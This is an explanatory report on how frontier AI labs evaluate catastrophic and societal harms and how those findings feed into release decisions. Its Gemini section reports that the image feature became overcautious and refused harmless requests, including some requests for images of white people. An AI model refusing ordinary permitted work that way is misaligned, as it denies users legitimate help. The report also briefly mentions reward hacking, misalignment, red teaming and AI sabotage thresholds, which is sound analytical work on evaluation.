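# Sociotechnical safety evaluation at frontier AI labs since 2023

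## Two research traditions and how a lab decides to release a model

Sociotechnical safety evaluation means testing an AI system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and since 2023 all three have evaluated them for catastrophic risk and societal harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and sudden harm, for example from a mass-casualty weapon, a major cyberattack or loss of control over AI. Societal harm comes from ordinary or widespread use, and includes discrimination, emotional dependence, misinformation and job losses.

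A lab can study both dangerous capabilities and societal harms but treat the findings very differently. It might hold back a model because of the results of a bioweapons test, yet publish a study of bias that nobody who approves releases reads. The question here is how far societal findings have influenced decisions about training, releasing and restricting models. It has roots in an older division between two groups of researchers.

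### Ethics research and safety research

AI ethics research starts from harm that people already suffer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the study of how technologies and societies shape each other. AI ethics is mainly concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency. If a hiring tool turned down qualified women more often than qualified men, an ethics researcher would examine the past hiring decisions in the training data, the employer who bought the tool, and the applicants who are harmed and have nowhere to appeal. The remedy may lie outside the software, in regulation or in giving affected people a say in the design.

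AI safety research focuses mainly on harm that has not happened yet. Roytburg and Miller trace its history to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that AI far more capable than humans could threaten human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, turned that worry into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the objective its designers measure without doing what they wanted. Another was how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Researchers now use "misalignment" as the general term for an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

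So when a system fails, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, and an ethics researcher tends to suspect an institution that has carried old inequalities into new software. The fields do overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, though researchers seldom work across the line. (Kasirzadeh is also affiliated with Google DeepMind.)

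Roytburg and Miller describe each side's main objection to the other. Ethics researchers argue that attention to improbable disasters takes money, talent and public concern away from people whom AI systems are harming now, and keeps postponing justice for them. Safety researchers and engineers reply that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" often gives a developer nothing specific to change in a model. The second objection matters a good deal inside a company, where people can easily praise a finding without acting on it if nobody can turn it into a test or a training target.

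The disagreement became an open quarrel in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, though they agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* gave their priorities as transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Mitchell called ignoring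 present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A one-sentence statement published on 30 May put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answered in Scientific American that the real threat was what AI tools already do, from wrongful arrests to discrimination in housing and health care. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. She also signed another statement about AI harms alongside Gebru and Google DeepMind researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers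 co-sign new statement*.

### What "sociotechnical" means

Suppose a translation model gets one sentence in two hundred wrong, on both restaurant menus and medicine labels. A tourist uses it to read a menu and orders the wrong soup. A pharmacy uses it to translate labels into Spanish, and it leaves the English word "once" unchanged. A patient then takes eleven tablets a day, because "once" means eleven in Spanish.

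Whether the mistake hurts anyone depends on things outside the model, such as whether someone at the pharmacy reads Spanish and checks the labels, and whether the patient has a reason to doubt what is printed on the box. Any harm falls on customers who cannot read the English original. An engineer who tests the model alone will record one error in two hundred and learn none of this. A sociotechnical evaluation would include the pharmacist, the patient and the shop's routine for checking labels, and it might lead to a change in that routine and not in the model. Google DeepMind tried to turn this idea into a testing scheme with its three-layer framework of October 2023.

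### From training to launch

A release decision is the choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes the steps for severe risks in some detail, so this section uses it as a guide, though the other labs arrange parts of the process differently.

The lab first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. This later stage, called post-training, produces a series of saved versions known as checkpoints. The lab is already making choices about harm during post-training, because it decides which answers to reward.

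Staff then test the checkpoints. Google DeepMind tests for severe risks with "early warning evaluations", which examine whether a model could help with specific threats, such as preparing a biological weapon. The testers try to give the model tools and extra computing time, so that the result reflects what others could get it to do after release. A new frontier model needs a full assessment before its first external deployment, and a later version needs another only if its abilities have grown enough to cast doubt on the earlier justification.

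Next the testers compare the results with the lab's capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability that call for more safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level.

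This comparison involves judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

If the model reaches no threshold, Google DeepMind treats its severe risk as acceptable. If it reaches one, staff add safeguards, such as filters, monitoring or checks on who the user is, and then estimate the risk that remains. For a critical capability level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider how widely the company plans to deploy the model and what competitors already offer. Google DeepMind reasons that one more model adds little risk if a rival's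 public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Because this standard depends on what competitors do, it can loosen as the rest of the industry becomes less strict.

A review body then decides whether to release the model. Google DeepMind permits external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but its framework does not identify that body or its members. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and notes that much still depends on internal judgement. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers.

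The lab publishes a system card with the model, reporting its tests and known risks. Google uses a shorter "model card" and separate safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long chapters on weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and also covers safeguards and account enforcement. A lab can also release a model to only some users. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Argon from the public for the time being and limit who could use it.

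After launch, the lab monitors use, acts against accounts that break its rules, and fixes safeguards that users have bypassed. Google DeepMind sends material changes to a safety case back to its governance function for review. Monitoring matters even more for societal harms because some of them, especially emotional dependence, may take months of ordinary use to appear.

### The three catastrophic-risk frameworks

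A catastrophic-risk framework is a lab's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Each of the three labs has one.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it was the first such policy from any company. Anthropic wrote it to address the most severe harms, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

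OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers it and eleven other company policies, all concerned with capabilities that would pose severe risk. The framework's second version, published in April 2025, tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of the framework published by April 2026. The framework covers the misuse of models for weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, as well as the dangers of misaligned AI and of AI that speeds up AI research.

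Two of the labs state that they handle other harms elsewhere. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic assigned "other concerns" to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its societal impacts research. Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's wider responsibility practices. Bias, emotional dependence and job loss therefore have no threshold in either document, and a bad result on one of them does not trigger the process that a bad result on bioweapons would. Such results may still affect a release. Google DeepMind notes that other considerations may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires, and a company can give a different committee the power to stop a launch.

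Catastrophic risk has a more formal route into release decisions than societal harm does, but the labs wrote the frameworks that set out this route and can change them. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It then separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a little over four months after version 3.0.

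### Four questions for judging integration

Integration here means that a finding about societal harm reaches decision-makers and can change what they do. On a parallel track, the lab studies the harm and publishes the results, but no release or safeguard decision depends on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar separation among researchers, which they call "compartmentalized coexistence". One group works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and nobody works out how the two interact. They grant that this arrangement can be useful because it lets people who disagree work in one institution. However, problems that fall between the two fields may be nobody's responsibility.

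Four questions help distinguish integration from a parallel track. Suppose a lab suspects that its model mistranslates medicine labels more often in Tagalog than in Spanish.

- Did the lab measure the harm before the decision? A comparison of the two languages during post-training could still alter the model. The same comparison a year after launch could only inform a repair or the next model.
- Did the result reach those who decide? The finding might appear in the papers for the launch review, or only in a conference talk by a research team that has no part in the review.
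- Did the lab define an unacceptable result in advance? If it had fixed the largest gap it would tolerate, a bad score would force a decision. Without such a limit, reviewers can look at almost any number and call it acceptable.
- What changed? The lab might delay the release, retrain the model, add a warning to the product or stop pharmacies from using it for labels. It might also change nothing and publish a paper.

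The answers often have to come from the labs' own documents, so some are uncertain. A system card can show that a test took place without showing whether anyone on the review body considered the results, and a lab may have acted on a finding without announcing it.

The questions also suit some harms better than others. A lab can measure a gap between languages in an afternoon, but dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks of conversation, so a missing pre-launch result on dependence is weaker evidence about the lab's priorities. Setting a limit in advance is also harder when the harm depends on who uses the model and where. This difficulty is not unique to societal harm, since labs have already based thresholds on "severe scale," which is also imprecise.

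## Google DeepMind's three-layer framework of 2023

In October 2023, thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for sociotechnical evaluation of generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. Their paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), also reviewed existing tests and found that most examined only the model.

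### Why testing the parts is not enough

The argument comes from safety engineering. An older approach developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings. Engineers examined how each component or step could fail and assumed that these checks together covered the whole system. This works badly when software and people interact with a lot of freedom, because an accident can happen without any part breaking. For example, a hospital's prescribing software might list doses in milligrams, as designed, while a nurse enters the numbers into a pump that expects micrograms. Separate checks of the software and the pump would miss this mismatch.

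Engineers such as Nancy Leveson therefore turned to "system safety", which studies how the parts, the people and the setting affect one another. Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to AI. As with the mistranslated medicine labels, the harm from a convincing fake news report depends on who asks for the report, who reads it and whether anyone checks it.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" still treats capability tests as essential because they can give an early sign of possible harm. The argument that harm depends on context is also weaker for abilities that would be disastrous if even a few people had them. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a lab would have reason to restrict it before learning much about its typical users.

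### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The framework has three layers, each of which adds more context. Researchers can work on all of them at the same time.

The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including the training data and the filters that block harmful output. Testers can ask human annotators to judge the model's output, run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an intended result), or try to provoke the model into misbehaving, which is called red teaming. Benchmarks take few enough resources that developers can repeat them throughout training, but they often measure something narrower than their names suggest. One test of harmful stereotypes included the association between "Norwegian" and "salmon". Many annotators are paid by the task, so they have a reason to hurry, and developers who merge annotators' ratings into a single label can lose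 a minority's objection. Red teamers find only the failures they think to test for, and new ones typically emerge after the public gets access.

At the human interaction layer, researchers study people using the system. They might run an experiment on whether a humanlike manner makes people trust a chatbot too much, or watch how different groups use a particular product. They can also monitor real use over months, which suits harms such as emotional attachment. Small experiments may miss a weak effect that would matter across millions of users, and the volunteers are often white, educated and from rich countries. Monitoring covers far more people but rarely reveals causes. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonely, the chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may have sought it out. Companies already employ user researchers, mostly to improve products, and seldom publish the results.

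The systemic impact layer concerns institutions, the economy and the natural environment. A hospital can pilot a system while researchers observe how care changes. But a pilot exposes some people to the system before anyone knows it is safe, and its results may not hold once everyone adopts the technology. Economists can assess a technology's effects after its release, but that is too late to change the model that caused the harm. They can also forecast the effects from the tasks that make up each job. Forecasts come early enough but involve a lot of guesswork, since an illustrator might produce more or lose her job if a model can do half of her tasks.

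### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market fell briefly. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned the incident in their only detailed case study, which was about misinformation.

At the capability layer, testers can start with factual accuracy by comparing a model's statements with Wikipedia or using TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm, because some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, fools nobody. Testers also need to measure how believable the output is and whether it concerns something of public importance, such as a protest just before an election. Automated scores for image realism exist, but critics have found that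 one common type matches human judgement poorly. For the Pentagon picture, testers would want to know whether a model could produce a realistic image of an attack on a government building, but they would have had few tests to choose from because most accuracy tests covered text.

Researchers at the human interaction layer measure whether people are deceived and whether they change their beliefs or behaviour. Several studies that Weidinger and colleagues cited found AI-generated misinformation more deceptive than human-made misinformation. People's politics and their trust in the source also affect what they believe, so an experiment with the Pentagon picture would need to vary both. Remedies need testing too, because when a platform labels some items as fake, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are accurate.

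At the systemic layer, evaluators would ask how the picture travelled from a social media account into newsrooms, and whether readers became more doubtful of genuine photographs afterwards. Researchers can track public trust in news or estimate how much false synthetic material is circulating. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, across places with different levels of access to ChatGPT to see whether people were contributing less to public knowledge. Such work is slow, and even a clear fall in trust would be hard to attribute to one company's model.

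The case study is a plan put together from earlier research. Weidinger and colleagues did not evaluate one model at all three layers or specify a result that should stop a release.

### What the survey found

To find out which harms researchers could already test for, Weidinger and colleagues first combined earlier lists of harms into six areas.

| Harm area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
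| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups, serving some worse than others, producing hateful content | Worse answers to questions that are not in English |
| Misinformation | Spreading false or misleading information | The Pentagon picture |
| Information and safety | Revealing private or dangerous information | Leaking credit card details, or explaining how to create a biological hazard |
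| Malicious use | Making deliberate harm cheaper or easier | Imitating a trusted person's voice to obtain bank details |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Manipulating people, making them dependent, or using their likeness or work without consent | A chatbot persuading someone to harm themselves |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Increasing inequality, worsening jobs, damaging nature | Lower pay for illustrators |

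Catastrophic and societal risks appear side by side in this list, even within a single area.

The team then collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system and reported the results. They coded each one by harm area, layer and the type of output it examined.

The biggest imbalance was between the layers. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a blog post about the survey, gave the shares as 85.6% for capability, 9.1% for human interaction and 5.3% for systemic impact.

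Several harm areas also had very few tests, including human autonomy and socioeconomic harm. Even the better-covered areas had large gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms the team found, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with links between gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Several bias benchmarks considered only binary gender or skin colour, so they would miss discrimination by age, religion, disability or class. These gaps exist partly because researchers reuse each other's tests. The benchmarks Winogender and Winobias came from work on the narrow problem of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias, and researchers who studied image generators copied the focus on gender and jobs.

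The remaining gap was in outputs other than text, which accounted for 75% of all the evaluations. Only four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video, although generative systems could already produce convincing voices and music. Speech recognition software was known to work better for some dialects than others, but nobody had a tool for checking whether speech generators had the same fault. The count for video was zero partly because the inclusion rule left out existing tests for harmful videos, which nobody had applied to generative systems.

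The survey relied heavily on what one group of researchers knew, and it could not include tests that companies kept private. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), written by much of the same team, repeated the survey with a systematic search of academic databases and company documents. It found more than 200 evaluations published by 15 December 2023. The number for representation and toxicity rose to 95, but there were still four for audio and none for video.

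*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the second survey as finding that under 6% of tests covered human interaction and under 10% covered wider context. In the blog post, human interaction had the larger share. The second survey may have covered more tests, or someone may have swapped the labels. In both accounts, the great majority of published tests looked only at the model and its output.

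### Who should test what

Weidinger and colleagues assigned the main responsibility for each layer to whoever seemed best placed to evaluate it. They thought model developers should test capabilities, because developers know the model and control how it develops, and that companies building applications on top of a model should study human interaction. They often preferred third parties, such as governments and civic groups, to evaluate systemic impact. Weidinger and Isaac put this more strongly, calling broader public stakeholders "uniquely positioned" to assess effects on society, the economy and the environment.

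There is a good case for this. A labour ministry has employment records and economists, can follow an industry for decades, and has no AI product to sell. Many systemic effects also come from several companies' models at once, so a lab that studied only its own users would miss part of these effects.

Medicine already uses a similar arrangement. Drug companies test their products before release, and afterwards companies, doctors and patients report side effects to public databases. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues described how a US database helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Outside monitoring worked there because companies had a duty to report problems and health authorities had the power to respond.

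In May 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme called ARIA for "sociotechnical testing and evaluation". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations, in scenarios that included planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. Staff tested the models, tried to provoke failures and had people use the applications in field tests. This covers much of Google DeepMind's first two layers. The third was largely missing, since NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* left effects on the workforce to a later expansion, if resources allowed.

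The division of labour is also hard to reconcile with some of the facts that Weidinger and colleagues reported. They noted that application developers may hold private data on how people use a product, so they are well placed to study systemic impact too. They added that the same organisation often builds both the model and the application. Google builds both, so by that reasoning it should carry out the first two kinds of testing itself, and it also holds much of the evidence needed for the third. It could start the third kind before launch, by making forecasts or studying how similar technologies affected jobs in the past.

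Asking outsiders to measure systemic impact is sensible, but it does not settle who has to act on the findings. An independent study of job losses will usually begin after a model is on the market, and under the scheme nobody is responsible for reporting the results to the people who approve the next model. A lab could follow the scheme fully, test its own model thoroughly, and leave the third layer to governments that lack the money and the data. Weidinger and colleagues instead described responsibility as shared across all the layers, and said that companies need ways to respond when pre-launch testing leaves gaps.

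### What makes an evaluation matter

Weidinger and colleagues thought that evaluations would improve safety only under four conditions:

- tests exist for the harms that matter
- developers run them regularly, beginning when they plan a system
- the results have real consequences
- the tests become more standardised and more independent of developers.

Regular testing is partly an answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a project, a team can easily change direction but knows little about the harm its product might do. Once the harm is clear, changing the product is expensive. Testing at several stages, including after launch, helps a company find some harms while the product is still easy to change and learn about others as they emerge.

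Developers who see the same bias score every week will learn how to improve it, whether or not the model becomes fairer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Weidinger and colleagues therefore wanted a separate group to keep some tests hidden from developers and use them only to judge whether a system is safe.

The demand that evaluations have real consequences matters most for whether societal findings affect releases. Companies would have to pay for skilled teams, separate from the developers, and give them enough computing power. The teams would have to finish in time to inform the release decision and report to the people making it. Because some harms will always escape testing, a company also needs to be able to delay a launch, cancel it or suspend a system already in use. Rauh and colleagues repeated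 this last requirement a year later.

Weidinger and colleagues did not specify how much bias or overreliance should delay a launch, or who in a company should make the final decision. They left the limits open because, in their view, a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair discussion that includes the people affected.

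Labs were less hesitant about catastrophic risk, for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their own capability thresholds. It was reasonable to insist on a legitimate process for societal harms, but without one, a company had no preset limit on how bad a bias result could be.

### The divide between ethics and safety research

Weidinger and colleagues also believed that generative AI was "forcing a collapse" of the separation between ethics and safety research, because the harms that worried researchers in each field could now come from the same model at about the same time.

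The framework's example of dangerous biological information supports the idea that one method can serve both fields. At the capability layer, testers check whether the model can produce the information. At the next layer, researchers might examine whether someone using the model as a laboratory assistant could accidentally make a dangerous compound by following its instructions, or how hard it would be for a person with bad intentions to get useful help. At the systemic layer, they could model how such a hazard would spread. In a 2023 post about extreme risks, Google DeepMind had similarly warned that model tests could miss risks that depend on social, political and economic forces.

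Evidence about researchers is less encouraging. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 ethics and safety papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The figures combine all the years, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed after 2023, and joint authorship is a poor measure of cooperation inside a company. They also sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, which suggests that many are interested in both. Still, the collapse looks more like a prediction than something that had happened by 2025.

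A 2025 paper on evaluation science did bring the two sides together. Laura Weidinger wrote it with researchers from Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, and with Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots". Weidinger, Raji and colleagues kept the idea of studying misinformation at several levels, but gave more attention to the institutions and money that good testing requires. They pointed out that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft gave free access to theirs. Long studies of users or labour markets would need additional money.

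Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, used the three layers to arrange a history of language technology, from early tests of isolated components to present concern about effects on society. They treated the layers as successive stages, although Weidinger and colleagues had said the layers had no chronological order. Google DeepMind drew on the framework research when it decided which risks to measure in Gemini, its main family of models.

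## How Google evaluated Gemini: shared methods, separate review councils

Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, two months after the three-layer framework came out. The technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), mentioned "impact assessments" of the models' possible benefits and harms to society, with more detail to follow. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) provided some of that detail the following April, describing how Google DeepMind had tested Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models.

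### Who sees the test prompts

Google wrote a policy for Gemini Ultra with rules on child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. Google DeepMind's safety teams checked how well the model followed it. Based on earlier releases, the teams expected people to ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so they paid particular attention to answers on those subjects.

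Google ran two kinds of evaluation on Gemini. Development evaluations were for the engineers building the model, who could run them on each checkpoint, see whether a change had made things better or worse, and adjust the training. Assurance evaluations were for the people deciding on release. They covered critical safety categories, and the engineers did not see the prompts.

Suppose a development test prompts the model to write a job reference for a nurse called Maria, and the reference praises her kindness but not her skill. Engineers can train the model until it writes Maria a good reference, but it may still write a weak one for an accountant called Fatima. Engineers who only rerun the nurse prompt will think they have solved the problem. An assurance test with new names and jobs could catch this. Keeping the assurance prompts private also makes them less likely to end up in the training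 data, where a model could memorise the right answers.

Google DeepMind's researchers had recommended hidden tests of this sort in their 2023 framework, and here the company followed their advice quite directly. The testers and engineers still worked for the same company, which chose the categories and judged the results. Outside organisations also tested Gemini before its release, but Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues did not name them or report what they found.

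Most of the testing was at the capability layer. The teams relied mainly on automatically scored benchmarks such as BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions to test for bias. They also used software to imitate human raters, because there were too many answers for people to rate. Human red teamers also tested Gemini, and could change their approach mid-conversation when an answer suggested a weakness. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues acknowledged that such tests leave out the people who use a model and the society around it.

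### What the two kinds of harm have in common

The April report divided harms by how well researchers knew them. Established harms include failures of child safety, biased representation and loss of privacy. Emerging risks include using AI to help produce bioweapons. This division is close to the one between societal harm and catastrophic risk, but some societal harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, were also fairly new.

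Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues found that evaluating established and emerging harms was "largely a shared enterprise". A team trying to get a model to give instructions for a poison and a team trying to get it to produce racist abuse both need early access to the model and an interface for people to rate its answers. Because some failures are rare, both also need software that can generate answers in bulk. Both may also expose their raters to distressing material. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Committee reviewed proposed tests with human participants and checked for training, limits on working hours, a living wage and a chance to opt out.

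The argument is convincing for tools and staff, but less so for interpreting the results. A single complete set of instructions for a nerve agent would be a serious failure, while bias often becomes visible only when a tester compares how the model treats different groups across many answers. The instructions would also be as dangerous in Tagalog as in English, but many social harms differ between cultures, so testers can't simply translate their English prompts.

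### The two councils

Google DeepMind had two internal review bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council is a panel of senior staff that reviews the company's work on ethical and safety grounds. The AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn about the assurance evaluations so that its members could interpret the results. Senior reviewers were therefore preparing to use the test results before the launch. A company that kept its ethics research entirely separate from its releases would have had no reason to arrange this. It is less clear what the reviewers could do with the results, because Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues did not say which scores would have worried the council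 or which council would have the final word if the two disagreed.

Both councils could also ask for new research. Reviews of early multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text, found that Google DeepMind needed better ways to measure discrimination across combinations of input and output. In response, researchers adopted existing tests and developed new ones for models that describe images and videos.

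In one such test, the model is given a photograph of a stranger and asked what level of education the person has. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so the model should say it doesn't know. If it guesses that a man in a suit has a degree and a man in overalls does not, it is relying on a stereotype that a text-only test could easily miss. The review changed what Google DeepMind measured, but there is no record of whether the new tests led anyone to retrain or delay a model.

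Separate councils are practical because someone who can judge a virology experiment may know little about discrimination in hiring. The separation alone does not prove that ethics had less power, but Google's responses when something went wrong and the limits it set beforehand show the difference more clearly.

### The suspension of Gemini's images of people

The new bias tests were for image-to-text models, but Google's most public failure came from a text-to-image feature.

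In early February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app generate images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, and America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. The app also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want, for example, football players who all look alike. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.

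Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but he did not describe the tests that Google had run before launch. The public account therefore shows which cases the tuning missed, but not whether testers never tried them or tried them and were ignored. A common kind of bias test, counting the women and dark-skinned people in pictures of doctors and judges, could have made matters worse, because the feature would probably have done very well on it. Testers also needed prompts for which showing a variety of people would be wrong.

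Better tests of Gemini Ultra would not necessarily have helped prevent the image failure, because Google had built the image feature on a separate model, Imagen 2. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues focused on the core models and explained that product teams later do their own testing, add filters, and launch gradually to trial users. They did not discuss the image failure, although they published two months after it.

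Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company had got it wrong, and promised improved launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Google began restoring images of people at the end of August, at first for paying users and in English. It had kept a heavily publicised feature off for six months because of how it represented people, though no published threshold required this. Societal harm could clearly stop a product, but the evidence came from users after launch, and Google acted after several days of public ridicule.

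### What Google publishes with a model

The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind introduced three months after the suspension, set no threshold for representation.

Google does not publish everything it tests, so a result missing from its later release documents may mean either that Google did not run the test or that it did not publish the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had run development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was coming. Google later published a six-page card, which the governance expert Kevin Bankston called "meager". He suggested in Fortune that Google either had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model or was withholding the results until all its users had access. Google promised a fuller report once per model family.

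By November 2025 the model card had two separate safety sections, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls "Ethics and Content Safety" and "Frontier Safety". The longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, covers only severe risks. The table compares how these documents treat several harms.

| Harm | Preset limit | Outside testing | Published result |
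|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A critical capability level with a public definition | Yes | Level not reached, with detailed evidence |
| Child safety | A launch threshold, without its value | None reported | Threshold met |
| Hate speech, harassment and other prohibited content | None given | None reported | Change in combined scores since Gemini 2.5 Pro |
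| Discrimination, emotional dependence, job losses | None given | None reported | No separate result |

Child safety is the important exception, because expert teams at Google set a threshold that the model had to meet before launch. Most countries ban sexual images of children, so Google did not have to work out for itself whether society would accept a limit. There is no comparable agreement on how much bias is too much.

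The card's list of prohibited content also includes dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Gemini Ultra's policy had included fairness and inclusion, which the newer list does not mention, though the list may be incomplete. Staff carried out "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release, according to the card, which doesn't identify the reviewers or include their conclusions.

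The content-safety scores are hard to interpret because they only give the change from the previous model. The rate of policy violations on text fell by 10.4 percentage points, which could mean a fall from 50% to about 40% or from 12% to about 2%. On questions about images, the score got worse by 3.1 points. Staff read the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious, and Google released the model.

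Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a slow decline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the image score then improved by 0.33 points. If the two tests were comparable, most of the earlier loss would remain. Google DeepMind warns that the results are not directly comparable because it keeps revising the tests, so readers can't tell from the cards whether Gemini has become safer over several releases.

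Google may report results this way partly because it publishes model cards so often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists sixteen Gemini cards published or updated between January and early November 2026. Automated comparisons can be run on that schedule, but a six-month study of how people use a chatbot would take too long.

Google DeepMind tests for severe risks differently. To judge whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone make a weapon, testers used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and realistic scenarios. Experts playing the attacker compared what they got from Gemini with what they could find on the web. Independent groups tested a similar, earlier version with their own methods and found that it might save time for technically trained people but was of minimal use to people with less training, and sometimes made things harder for them. Google DeepMind considered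 these findings when it decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level.

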